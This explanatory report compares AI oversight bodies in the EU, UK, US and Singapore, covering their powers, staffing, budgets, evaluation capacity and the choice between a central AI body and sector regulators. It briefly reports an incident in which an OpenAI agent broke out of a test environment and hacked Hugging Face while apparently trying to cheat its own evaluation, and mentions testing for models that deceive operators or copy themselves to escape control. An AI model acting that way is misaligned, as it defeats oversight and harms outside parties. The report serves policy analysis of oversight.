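# Central and distributed AI oversight: the EU AI Office and Board and the national AI safety institutes

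## What AI oversight bodies do and how they can be arranged

AI oversight bodies are public organisations that examine advanced artificial intelligence for governments and, in some cases, regulate the companies that make it. The British government opened what it described as the first such body in November 2023, and within a year the United States, the European Union and Singapore had their own.

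AI oversight bodies differ in what they do and which institutions house them. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act. It works alongside an AI Board of member-state representatives. The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency. Singapore's AI Safety Institute is based at a university.

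### What the bodies examine

These bodies focus mostly on general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, a model is general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and companies can build it into many other products. The same model may answer questions in a chatbot, write code for a bank and summarise patients' notes in a hospital. The Act has separate rules for the model and for the AI systems built on it, and largely separate authorities supervise the two. The provider is the company that develops a model or system and places it on the market under its own name.

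Systemic risk, in the Act, is the risk that the most capable of these models will cause large-scale harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, which can spread through every product containing the model. A fault in a model used in thousands of products can appear in all of them at once, whereas a fault in one firm's CV-sorting software hurts that firm's applicants. The legal definition ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. Read literally, this definition could drop a model from the category because its competitors had improved, even if it was as dangerous as before. The EU's AI Office therefore has to keep deciding which models count.

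A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. The British institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), sorted evaluations into four areas. Evaluators would check whether a model helps people commit cybercrime or acquire weapons, whether attackers can break its safeguards, and whether it might escape human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself. The fourth area was harm to society, including bias, though the government took bias off the institute's agenda in February 2025.

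An evaluation can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it is much worse at showing that the model is unable to, because a better prompt or more time might have revealed the ability. In 2023, the British department warned that evaluations might miss the limits of a model's capabilities, and it ruled out using them to certify any system as safe.

Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before a model's release, while the developer can still fix what the testers find. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, setting up such tests was the institute's first task. NIST reported that the American and British institutes later carried out one jointly. Testers depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model. Once a model is released as open-weight, anybody can download and run it, so testers no longer need permission.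 The American centre assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, after the Chinese company Z.ai published it in June 2026.

### Four jobs

AI oversight covers four jobs: testing, writing standards and guidance, enforcing the law, and coordinating other authorities. They require different staff and legal bases, and much confusion about oversight bodies comes from treating the four jobs as one.

Standards and guidance set out what a careful company should do. The AI Office draws up codes of practice with developers and scientists, and prepares guidelines on how to comply with the Act. NIST works with industry on voluntary standards. One example is CAISSI's draft on measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person could have done without it. NIST is inviting public comment on the draft until 22 February 2027.

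When a company may have broken a rule, an enforcer investigates, demands documents, orders the company to fix the problem and, if necessary, fines it. Of the bodies compared here, only the AI Office does this. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists the office's powers to evaluate general-purpose models, request information and corrective measures from providers, and apply sanctions.

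The least visible job of oversight bodies is coordination, which keeps authorities that apply the same law from applying it differently. The AI Board exists to do this for the EU's AI Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the current Act published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the Board's rules. Each member state sends one representative, one of whom chairs the Board. In an advisory role, the Board shares expertise among national authorities, tries to align their practices and issues opinions. The AI Office attends without a vote, but it provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda, which probably gives it more influence than the voting rule suggests. In the United States, CAISI develops evaluation methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

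Testing and enforcement depend on each other. Without the ability to test, an enforcer has to take the company's documents largely on trust. A body that only tests may find something alarming but must rely on the company or another authority to act on it.

### Regulators and institutes

Unlike a regulator, which can compel and punish companies, an AI safety institute usually tests models by agreement. According to its founding paper, the British institute "is not a regulator", shares information with companies voluntarily, and is not responsible for decisions to release a model. CAISI also works through voluntary agreements with developers.

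Three years on, the British position had not changed much. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that AI had reached a tipping point. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he then asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He could only make requests and offers because the institute cannot compel companies to cooperate.

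Testing by agreement may still be useful. By its own account, the AI Security Institute gets leading models before release and has privileged access to how companies develop them. Developers are plausibly more open with a body that cannot fine them. A voluntary tester may also see a model at a stage that the AI Office's powers do not clearly reach, because the AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. The weakness is that companies can withdraw this access.

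The AI Office and the institutes therefore overlap only partly. Both develop methods and benchmarks for evaluating models, but they differ in what they can do when a company refuses to cooperate. The phrase "the AI Office's powers" is shorthand for powers that belong to the Commission as a whole, although the Office does the work. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* made the Office part of one of the Commission's departments, and every reference to the Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission.

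These bodies have duties besides oversight. The 2024 decision tasks the AI Office with speeding up the development and use of trustworthy AI in Europe. CAISI's tasks include protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An assessment of such a body should cover all its duties, because promotion and supervision compete for the same staff and can call for different decisions.

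### Three senses of "centralised"

People who argue over whether AI oversight should be centralised or distributed may be arguing about three different things.

One choice is whether to divide oversight by sector. A country can create a single regulator for AI, or it can leave AI in medicine to the medicines regulator and AI in banking to the financial one, as Britain has so far done. In 2024 the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* summarised a report in favour of keeping the British approach. Many of the harms in question, from breaches of privacy to misinformation, already fall to existing regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office (data protection) and Ofcom (communications). The report acknowledged that these regulators often lack the money, expertise and powers to deal with AI. It also recommended that the AI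 Safety Institute stay out of regulation. Its advisers included staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, which have an obvious interest in how AI is regulated. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but not to dismiss it.

Oversight can also be divided between levels of government. In the EU, these are the EU institutions and the member states, and in a federation they are the national government and the states or provinces. If each member state had a single AI regulator for all sectors, oversight would be centralised by sector but distributed by level.

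Oversight arrangements differ in whether one body both tests models and enforces the law, or separate bodies do each. Combining the two functions gets technical findings quickly to the people who can act on them, but separating them may keep companies willing to be open with the testers.

The four cases fall in different places:

- **European Union:** one AI law covers most sectors, Brussels supervises general-purpose models while member states supervise most other AI systems, and the AI Office both tests models and enforces the rules on them.
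- **United Kingdom:** sector regulators enforce the law in their own fields, a single national institute holds the specialised AI expertise, and testing stays apart from enforcement.
- **United States:** existing agencies keep their sectors, CAISSI works at the federal level, and it combines testing with voluntary standards but leaves enforcement to others.
- **Singapore:** regulators such as the Monetary Authority keep their own fields, the city-state has no second level of government to share the work with, and the testing body is in a university, well away from enforcement.

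### Foundings and names

The names have changed often enough to cause real trouble for anyone reading older documents.

- **November 2023:** The British government turns its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*.
- **November 2023:** The Biden administration establishes the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, according to the Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.
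- **21 February 2024:** The decision founding the EU AI Office takes effect.
- **May 2024:** Singapore's government designates the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as the country's AI Safety Institute.
- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act, which also creates the AI Board, enters into force. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) gives the date.
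- **14 February 2025:** The British institute becomes the AI Security Institute, a change announced in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.
- **3 June 2025:** The Trump administration announces that the US AI Safety Institute will become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stays within NIST (2025).
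- **22 July 2026:** The British government announces the AI Security Institute's move from the science department to the Cabinet Office, in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.
- **27 July 2026:** The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act, enters into force.
- **Autumn 2026:** CAISI becomes CAISSI, with an extra S for "Super Intelligence". That is now the US government's official term for AI of every kind, under an order described in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

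### The questions for a designer or a judge

Anyone designing or assessing an oversight body faces a series of questions, and their order matters somewhat. For example, a government that cannot hire evaluators has little use for a legal power to evaluate.

1. What expertise must the state employ itself, and how can it hire the people?
2. Should that expertise go into one AI body or be spread over the sector regulators?
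3. If there is a central body, what legal powers does it need?
4. Where there is more than one level of government, which level supervises what?
5. If the body has no legal powers, how much can it achieve by agreement with the companies?
6. Does it belong in a ministry, a standards agency or a university, and how much of the work can it share with partners abroad?
7. How can the government keep the body from adding more burden than protection?
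8. When something went wrong, what did the body know, and what was it able to do?

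## Deciding what expertise the state must employ, and hiring it

A government without technical staff can't tell whether the safety reports AI companies publish are complete and honest. The companies trained the models and tested them before anyone outside saw them, and they write about them at length. If their reports were complete and honest, reading them would be the cheapest form of oversight, and a government would need only a few lawyers to do it.

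In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments had too little information about AI to govern it well, and that calling in experts whenever something came up was too slow. They expected things to get worse unless governments learned to measure AI themselves, with companies releasing systems that took officials by surprise, lawmakers reacting in a hurry, and industry paying for measurement schemes that suited its own interests. Clark worked at Anthropic, so the warning came partly from within the industry.

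Some of it has come true. The Institute for Progress, or IFP, concluded that the US government was largely unprepared when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in 2026, although it had had more than a year of warning that models would soon be able to carry out large cyberattacks on their own. (IFP wants more money for the US centre, so it has a reason to put this strongly.)

Test results are not much use to a reader who has never run a test. Suppose a company reports that its model failed four-fifths of the tasks in a hacking test. The model may be bad at hacking, or the testers may have given it poor tools or chosen tasks that no real attacker would bother with. Someone who has run such tests is more likely than a lawyer to ask about this. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, adds that benchmarks (standard sets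 of test tasks) often miss important capabilities, so even an honestly reported score can mislead.

A government that hires an outside firm to do the checking still needs enough expertise to judge that firm's work. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) notes in its review of earlier research that private auditors do poor work when they share interests with the company they audit. Without that expertise, the government cannot tell a careful evaluator from a lenient one, and the lenient one is likely to be cheaper.

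NIST's research on face recognition is a good precedent for doing the work inside government. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project showed that commercial face-analysis software worked less well for some genders and skin types than for others. According to Whittlestone and Clark, the project built on data and methods that NIST had developed earlier. NIST then tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems itself and found large differences between demographic groups.

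That example also shows where the 2021 proposal falls short. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test only what any customer could buy, and explicitly ruled out privileged access to companies' internal work. This is enough for face recognition, but not for a model that could do damage before it goes on sale. *The Closing Window* warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed.

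### The work that needs technical staff

Deciding which models fall under the strictest rules takes technical expertise. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, but developers don't always publish that number. When the research group Epoch AI counted the models above the threshold, it had to search benchmark results for lesser-known models that scored as well as the weakest models known to exceed it. Officials applying the threshold must be able to follow that kind of inference and notice when better training methods make the threshold obsolete. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, similarly said in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that setting compute thresholds takes people who know how developers train and deploy models.

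Reading safety reports will probably take more hours than any other task. The reader has to work out whether the company left a risk off its list, whether its tests could have found the problems they were designed to detect, and whether the safeguards it tested are the ones in the product.

When documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that this can include access to the source code. Stein and colleagues divide evaluation into developing a test, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. The skill required depends on how much of the model the testers can see. In a black-box test, they see only its inputs and outputs, as a user would. In a white-box test, they can examine its internal workings, and a grey-box test falls in between.

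Officials also need technical judgement to assess incidents. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the agent had been trying to cheat on its own evaluation. Officials cannot tell from the law alone whether the fault lay in the model, the test environment or both.

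Overseeing AI takes a wide range of skills. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applicants, lists ten sub-profiles under "technology specialist" alone. They include specialists in protecting models from theft, in models' internals, in chips and data centres, and in biological weapons or loss of control. Few candidates will cover more than two or three of the ten. A unit with one person for each would lose a whole field whenever someone resigned.

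### Employees, secondees, contractors and auditors

A government can employ these people, borrow them, hire them for a single job, or make the companies pay for private auditors. Stein and colleagues looked at how eight American and one European auditing regimes in other fields divide the work. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at every step, from writing the tests to judging the results. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the state checks only the auditors. The state generally did more of the work itself where the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain and an accident would hurt outsiders.

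The study did not measure whether any of the nine regimes worked, a large limitation that it acknowledges. It recorded who does what and assumed that a regime works better when the auditors suit the risk. Still, established practice in aviation and nuclear power offers some guidance.

**Employees** are the most independent of the four, because the company neither chooses nor pays them. They can get security clearances, and the government keeps what they learn. Whittlestone and Clark also expected them to be useful to the rest of government as advisers on fast-moving technology. But governments hire slowly and cannot expand a team quickly. Some employees will also hope to work for the companies later, so even they are not perfectly independent.

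**Secondees** are on loan from another agency, a university or a company. They can start sooner, and the government may not have to fit them into its own pay scale. Their knowledge is current, but the government loses it when the loan ends. A secondee from an AI company also has a conflict of interest. For the most demanding evaluations, Stein and colleagues suggest that officials and appointed experts could work in one team with senior people from the developer. This seems sensible for understanding a model but unwise for judging it. Borrowing from a public agency is safer. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, already supports the department that contains the AI Office.

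**Contractors** whom the state picks and pays make sense for rare skills that a unit needs only occasionally. The AI Office can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel, its group of 60 independent experts, to evaluate models. But Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to assess the most advanced models as even smaller than the Office's own staff, and many of them probably consult for the developers. Tendering is also slow, but a government can speed it up by approving a list of experts in advance.

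**Private auditors** whom the companies choose and pay can expand as the industry grows, which no public body can do. But they have a reason to be lenient, because they want the company to hire them again. Stein and colleagues would let private auditors check companies' management and most of their security, and run standard benchmarks, if the state accredits the auditors and punishes bad work. They would have public bodies run safety-critical tests that involve deep access to the model.

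A government can therefore buy in much of the testing, but not the judgement of what the results mean. Whittlestone and Clark reached a similar view by a different argument. They would let outsiders do part of the work as long as officials set its aims and keep the core data and tools.

### Staff and money

Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from 36 to more than 140, and most are right because they count different things.

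The highest figure, 140, covers the whole Office. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the European Parliament in June 2026 that more than 40 of the 140 staff worked in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The others include people who work on robotics and on promoting AI in Europe.

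Stan gave the figure of 36 on 28 July 2026 for what she calls the evaluation unit, which is almost certainly the AI safety unit, known inside the Commission as A3. A few days later tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report based on Politico's, put the same unit at 37 officials. It is not clear why Virkkunen's count was higher. Some people may have left, or she may have included temporary staff whom the journalists left out. In late September the figure in the New York Times was again about 40, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. For practical purposes, the unit has about 40 people.

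Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the combined staff of the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit (A2) at 71 around 1 August 2026. This is the best single figure for the number of people who supervise companies under the Act.

The Commission expects to fill about 40 more posts across those two units during 2027, if the budget allows. They include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technologists. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 110 people. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) mentions 38 additional people, which probably refers to the same posts. If so, those people would not have started monitoring anyone in August, because the Commission was accepting applications until 8 September. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support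 centralized operations* gives a larger number, 53, which includes staff for a scheme that lets companies try out AI systems under supervision. The plans may overlap, so adding these numbers together could count the same posts twice.

Pour Demain, a policy organisation, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That number should be compared with the 40 people in the safety unit, or at most with the 71, rather than with the whole staff of 140. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for over 200 people in the two units by the end of 2025 in *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Seven months after that date, the units had about a third of that number.

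The British institute is much larger. According to Transformer, it had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute put its technical staff at more than 100, which exceeds the total staff of the AI Office's two supervisory units. It reported funding of £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The available comparison with the AI Office's funding is old. Figures from the Center for Future Generations, quoted by Transformer, put initial funding at €46.5 million for the Office and £100 million for the British institute, but these sums are a poor guide to what either spends in a year.

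The US centre has the most work relative to its budget. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to Congress to ask for more funding (ARI, 2026). They put the centre's latest allocation at $10 million, out of $55 million for NIST's AI research and $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, agreed that it would benefit from more resources but does not seem to have named a sum.

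Obernolte's number is close to a more detailed estimate by IFP, which priced the tasks that the government had given the centre: $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards, $13.7 million to monitor AI and run the evaluations, $10.2 million to share findings and work with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million to bring experts into government. These add up to $52 million. Computing, contractors and other staff bring the total to as much as $84 million.

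In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the British institute had almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. If the British institute still had about 250 people, the centre had about 80 at most. The funding ratio fits the other figures less well, because the British institute's £66 million is about $89 million, nearly nine times the $10 million from Congress. A ratio of six implies that the centre had about $15 million, so it may have been drawing on other NIST money.

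Singapore's institute does not appear to have published a headcount or budget. A headcount would be hard to compare with other institutes' headcounts because university researchers may divide their time between several projects.

| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140 (June 2026), 71 of them in the two supervisory units (August 2026) | €46.5 million at the start |
| UK institute | About 250 (August 2025); more than 100 technical staff (June 2026) | £66 million a year (June 2026) |
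| US centre | About 80 at most (July 2026, worked out from the UK figure) | $10 million from Congress (April 2026) |
| Singapore's institute | No public figure | No public figure |

### Recruiting in Brussels and London

In autumn 2025 the AI Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax to pay, according to Transformer. This is good money in most of Europe, but technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million. The Commission's pay scales are rigid, so a manager who finds the right person cannot simply offer more.

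Pay cannot be the whole explanation, though. The British institute pays more than the civil service normally does but cannot match the companies, and it still hired Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025. Some good people will evidently take a large pay cut to work for a government, which leaves the question of why more of them do it in London.

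Nationality is probably a large part of the answer. The Commission hires only EU citizens, and it is under pressure to balance its hiring among the 27 member states. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that he thought the balance was a political wish and not a formal rule. The European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), a vacancy notice from the AI Office, does however refer to a list of under-represented member states. The British institute, by contrast, advertises many of its technical jobs to nearly all nationalities. According to Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface, few AI experts have a European nationality, and the ones in demand often move to the United States or to cities like London and Paris.

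Candidates also need a second EU language, and hiring takes time. Applicants for the 2027 posts had to register in the EU's recruitment database and fill in a separate form by September 2026. The Commission keeps the forms and looks through them whenever a post falls vacant. It may then invite the best matches to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview or both, and passing the test does not guarantee a job. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that people took other jobs while they waited.

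Successful candidates get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. This limit is odd, because the main reason to employ evaluators directly is that they accumulate knowledge, which they take with them when they leave. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain wants the Commission to offer secure contracts as well as competitive pay.

Senior posts took just as long to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, whose appointment Bertuzzi (2025) reported in December 2025. Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of telecoms policy, but no experience in AI safety. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced in August 2026 that it had filled the post with Alessandro Abate of Oxford (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act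 rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

The British government had deliberately avoided much of this. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Transformer that the government had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like a start-up. The institute's task was also easier in some ways, because it could hire for one subject, advanced AI, and had no law to enforce. So nobody can say how much of the gap comes from pay, citizenship rules or hiring speed. Citizenship rules and slow hiring would cost the Commission the least money to fix, although dropping the citizenship requirement would be politically difficult.

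In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as head of the US centre. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Most people with experience of building advanced models gained it at a handful of companies, so a government that quarrels with one of those companies loses part of an already small pool of candidates.

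### How many models 40 people could test

The capacity of a unit like the AI Office's can be roughly estimated. In early 2024, Stein and colleagues asked 11 experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profit groups how much staff time it would take to evaluate one advanced model or one major update. The estimates below are for one to three years later and assume that the risks are high. A person-month is one person working full-time for a month.

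| Task | Low estimate (person-months) | High estimate (person-months) |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting the model's training and design | 1 | 2 |
| Running benchmarks | 0.75 | 2 |
| Having experts probe for dangerous knowledge | 10 | 100 |
| Drawing out hidden abilities with extra tools | 10 | 100 |
| Studying how people use the model | 10 | 100 |
| Studying its effects on society | 10 | 100 |
| Judging the evidence | 3 | 20 |
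| Managing the project | 2 | 5 |
| **Total** | **about 47** | **429** |

A unit of 40 people would have 150 person-months a year for evaluations (40 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 10). This assumes that three-quarters of them are technical, that the technical staff spend half their time on evaluations and the rest on reading reports, writing guidance and handling incidents, and that they work ten months of the year after holidays, illness and training. The unit could complete about three full evaluations a year at the low estimate, but would need almost three years for one at the high estimate.

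Even the low estimate may be too optimistic, because it assumes that all eight tasks take little work. But a unit that has already built its tests can reuse them on the next model, and AI agents can probably take over some of the engineering that the experts counted in human hours.

Epoch AI recorded the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold, in February 2025, and projected that there would soon be around 30. If reaching that number took two years, 15 models a year would need testing, and the unit could fully evaluate about one in five of them. Models above the Act's threshold but below 10^26 operations would add to the total.

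The American record looks much better than this. NIST reported that the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026. If the count starts with the institute's founding in November 2023, the centre completed about 16 a year with at most 80 or so people, which is equivalent to eight a year for a unit of 40. If it starts with the change of name in June 2025, the equivalent is about 22 a year. Either way, a typical American evaluation must have been a much smaller job than the one in the table, perhaps a test of a single risk. So 40 people can evaluate most of the important new models briefly or a few thoroughly, and they need to decide in advance which ones to evaluate thoroughly.

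Outsourcing helps only to a limited extent. Benchmarks are the easiest part to give to private firms, but at the low estimate they take less than 2 per cent of the time. Paying universities to study users and effects on society would save 20 of the 47 person-months and let the unit complete five or six evaluations a year instead of three. The rest is mostly sensitive work that Stein and colleagues want the state to do itself.

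They also estimated the total staff needed by taking other American regulators' staff per dollar of industry revenue and applying that ratio to the AI industry. The ratio for aviation gave 600 to 900 people, the ratio for medical devices 100 to 200, and the ratio for cybersecurity at nuclear plants as many as 2,000. The last figure was extrapolated from a team of about 40, which shows how rough the method is. They settled on "100s" of staff for a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU. Pour Demain's 160 is near the bottom of that range. On the assumptions used here, 160 people could complete about 13 full evaluations a year at the low estimate, nearly enough for the 15 largest new models.

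## Choosing between one AI body and many sector regulators

A government that employs a few dozen AI specialists can gather them in one body or spread them over the regulators that already oversee medicine, banking, aviation and other fields. Spreading them would leave each regulator with little capacity to evaluate models. If ten regulators shared 40 specialists, each would have four, who would have about 15 person-months a year for evaluations on the assumptions used for the AI Office. Each regulator would then need just over three years to evaluate one advanced model thoroughly, even at the low estimate of 47 person-months.

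Before general-purpose models existed, American lawyers were already debating whether AI needed its own regulator. Calo's *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Brookings, 2014) proposed a small federal body to advise other agencies on robots and AI. Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) called for a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that could keep dangerous algorithms off the market. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, advised Congress not to create an AI "super-regulator". *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Cihon, Maas and Kemp, considered the question for international organisations and concluded that the design of a central body matters more than whether one exists.

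The United States has not settled whether to have one AI body or many sector regulators. Representative Pramila Jayapal released a framework in October 2026 under which a new National AI Charter Authority would license AI companies worth less than $1 billion and Congress would approve the larger ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu would rather use an existing department, and his bill would let Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful systems (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

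### What a single body does better

Tutt expected one agency to attract better people than ten agencies or fifty states could. Cihon and colleagues made a similar point about international organisations, each of which has to pay for its own machine-learning experts. The argument depends on experts being scarce and on different sectors needing the same ones. Both conditions are currently true of general-purpose models. The second is less true of narrow software, such as a program that only reads X-rays, where a radiologist may be more useful to the regulator than an expert on language models.

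Guha and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the shortage. A new agency might fail to hire enough people, or might take them from agencies that already had too few. How much this matters depends on where the recruits come from. The British institute hired some of its senior people from DeepMind and OpenAI, which took no staff from other public bodies, but it also hired at least two people from the AI Office.

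A single body would also give the rules one interpretation. Tutt worried that the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane, and that two agencies would then regulate it differently. That was speculation in 2017, but banks and hospitals now use the same few models. Separate bodies can work against each other for a long time. Cihon and colleagues give the example of the Montreal Protocol, under which governments encouraged hydrofluorocarbons because they spare the ozone layer. Hydrofluorocarbons are also potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to resolve the conflict.

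But regulators are sometimes right to treat the same model differently. A model that gets one answer in a hundred wrong may be fine for drafting letters to bank customers but unacceptable for calculating drug doses. The two sectors' regulators should agree on the error rate, but they can reasonably disagree about whether it is tolerable. The case for uniformity is therefore much stronger for facts about a model than for decisions about where people may use it.

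With a central body, each developer would deal with one authority instead of answering the same questions from several, and officials could see everything the developer had told the state. This works well for developers, because there are few of them and they sell to every sector, but not for a hospital, which already answers to a health regulator and would have to deal with a second authority.

Finally, some dangers fall outside every sector, such as a model that might escape its developer's control, which no banking or medicines regulator is responsible for preventing. Tutt borrowed an argument from Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren, who had studied consumer credit in the United States. Bank regulators had the authority to protect borrowers but little interest in doing so, while the Federal Trade Commission was interested but lacked the authority. Little was done as a result, and Bar-Gill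 and Warren concluded that a single agency should have both.

The comparison works only if existing law leaves a gap. Guha and colleagues thought people were too quick to see one. They discussed the fear that a chatbot could help an amateur create a pandemic virus. Making biological weapons is already illegal, and the amateur would still need a company to synthesise the genetic material, so they suggested that inspecting such companies might do more good than regulating chatbots. That was a fair point in 2023, when it was unclear how much a chatbot could tell an amateur beyond what was on Wikipedia. The argument does not apply to a model that breaks into computers by itself, because there is no such company to inspect.

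A government can fill a gap in oversight by assigning the work to an existing department, as Lieu proposes, but it still has to define that department's job correctly. Lieu introduced his bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents in structured testing. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have applied to it.

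### What a single body does worse

Guha and colleagues count at least eight US agencies that already have some authority over AI. A new agency would know less than these agencies do about employment, finance or medical devices, and Congress would have to decide which of their powers to transfer to it.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) recently reviewed how financial firms were preparing for AI models that can find weaknesses in software. According to Mondaq, it found that a firm's controls and human oversight mattered more than its choice of model. The models were finding weaknesses faster than the firms' engineers could fix them. Specialists who test models but have never seen how a bank changes its software would probably have missed this.

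But sector regulators make their own mistakes when the technology is unfamiliar. Calo described how the US aviation regulator treated drones as a safety problem and considered their effect on privacy only under heavy outside pressure. Some critics thought the FDA had approved surgical robots too quickly by treating them as a form of keyhole surgery. When a robot failed, surgeons had to finish by hand, which kept the patient under anaesthetic for longer.

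O'Brien (2022), in *Do We Need a New Digital Regulatory Agency in the U.S.?*, would solve this by improving technical literacy in the existing agencies. That would help them read test results, but would not give a team of four time to run the tests. The loss of sector knowledge is a much stronger objection to a central body that replaces the sector regulators than to one that works alongside them. Tutt thought a central agency would be worth having even if other agencies kept their main powers, although he would have preferred to give it final authority over algorithms in every product.

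Centralised institutions are also brittle, according to Cihon and colleagues, because one failure affects everything they do, whereas a patchwork fails completely only if every part fails together. They add that a central body that achieves little but survives can block a better one. Recent events support their argument. The US centre lost its new head after four days, and the AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head for well over a year.

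But having several regulators protects against the failure of one only if they fail for different reasons. If they all lack technical staff, they will all miss the same faults. Some of Cihon and colleagues' other evidence comes from treaties and has little bearing on national agencies. For example, the Uruguay round of trade talks took 91 months and involved 125 parties, but a parliament can create a national regulator without the agreement of other countries.

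Capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, is harder to judge. A central body gives lobbyists one place to go, but a large company can afford to lobby ten regulators, while a consumer group may struggle to keep up with two. Cihon and colleagues accept both points. Tutt admitted that concentrated authority carried this risk but thought incoherence and inaction were more likely dangers. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns that an FDA for AI might be reduced to box-ticking certification and distract from agencies' existing enforcement powers.

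The small number of developers probably matters more than the number of regulators. A body that oversees half a dozen companies, needs their cooperation to see unreleased models and recruits from their staff is vulnerable to their influence wherever the government puts it. Splitting the work among ten sector regulators would do little to reduce that vulnerability, because all ten would depend on the same companies for information about the models.

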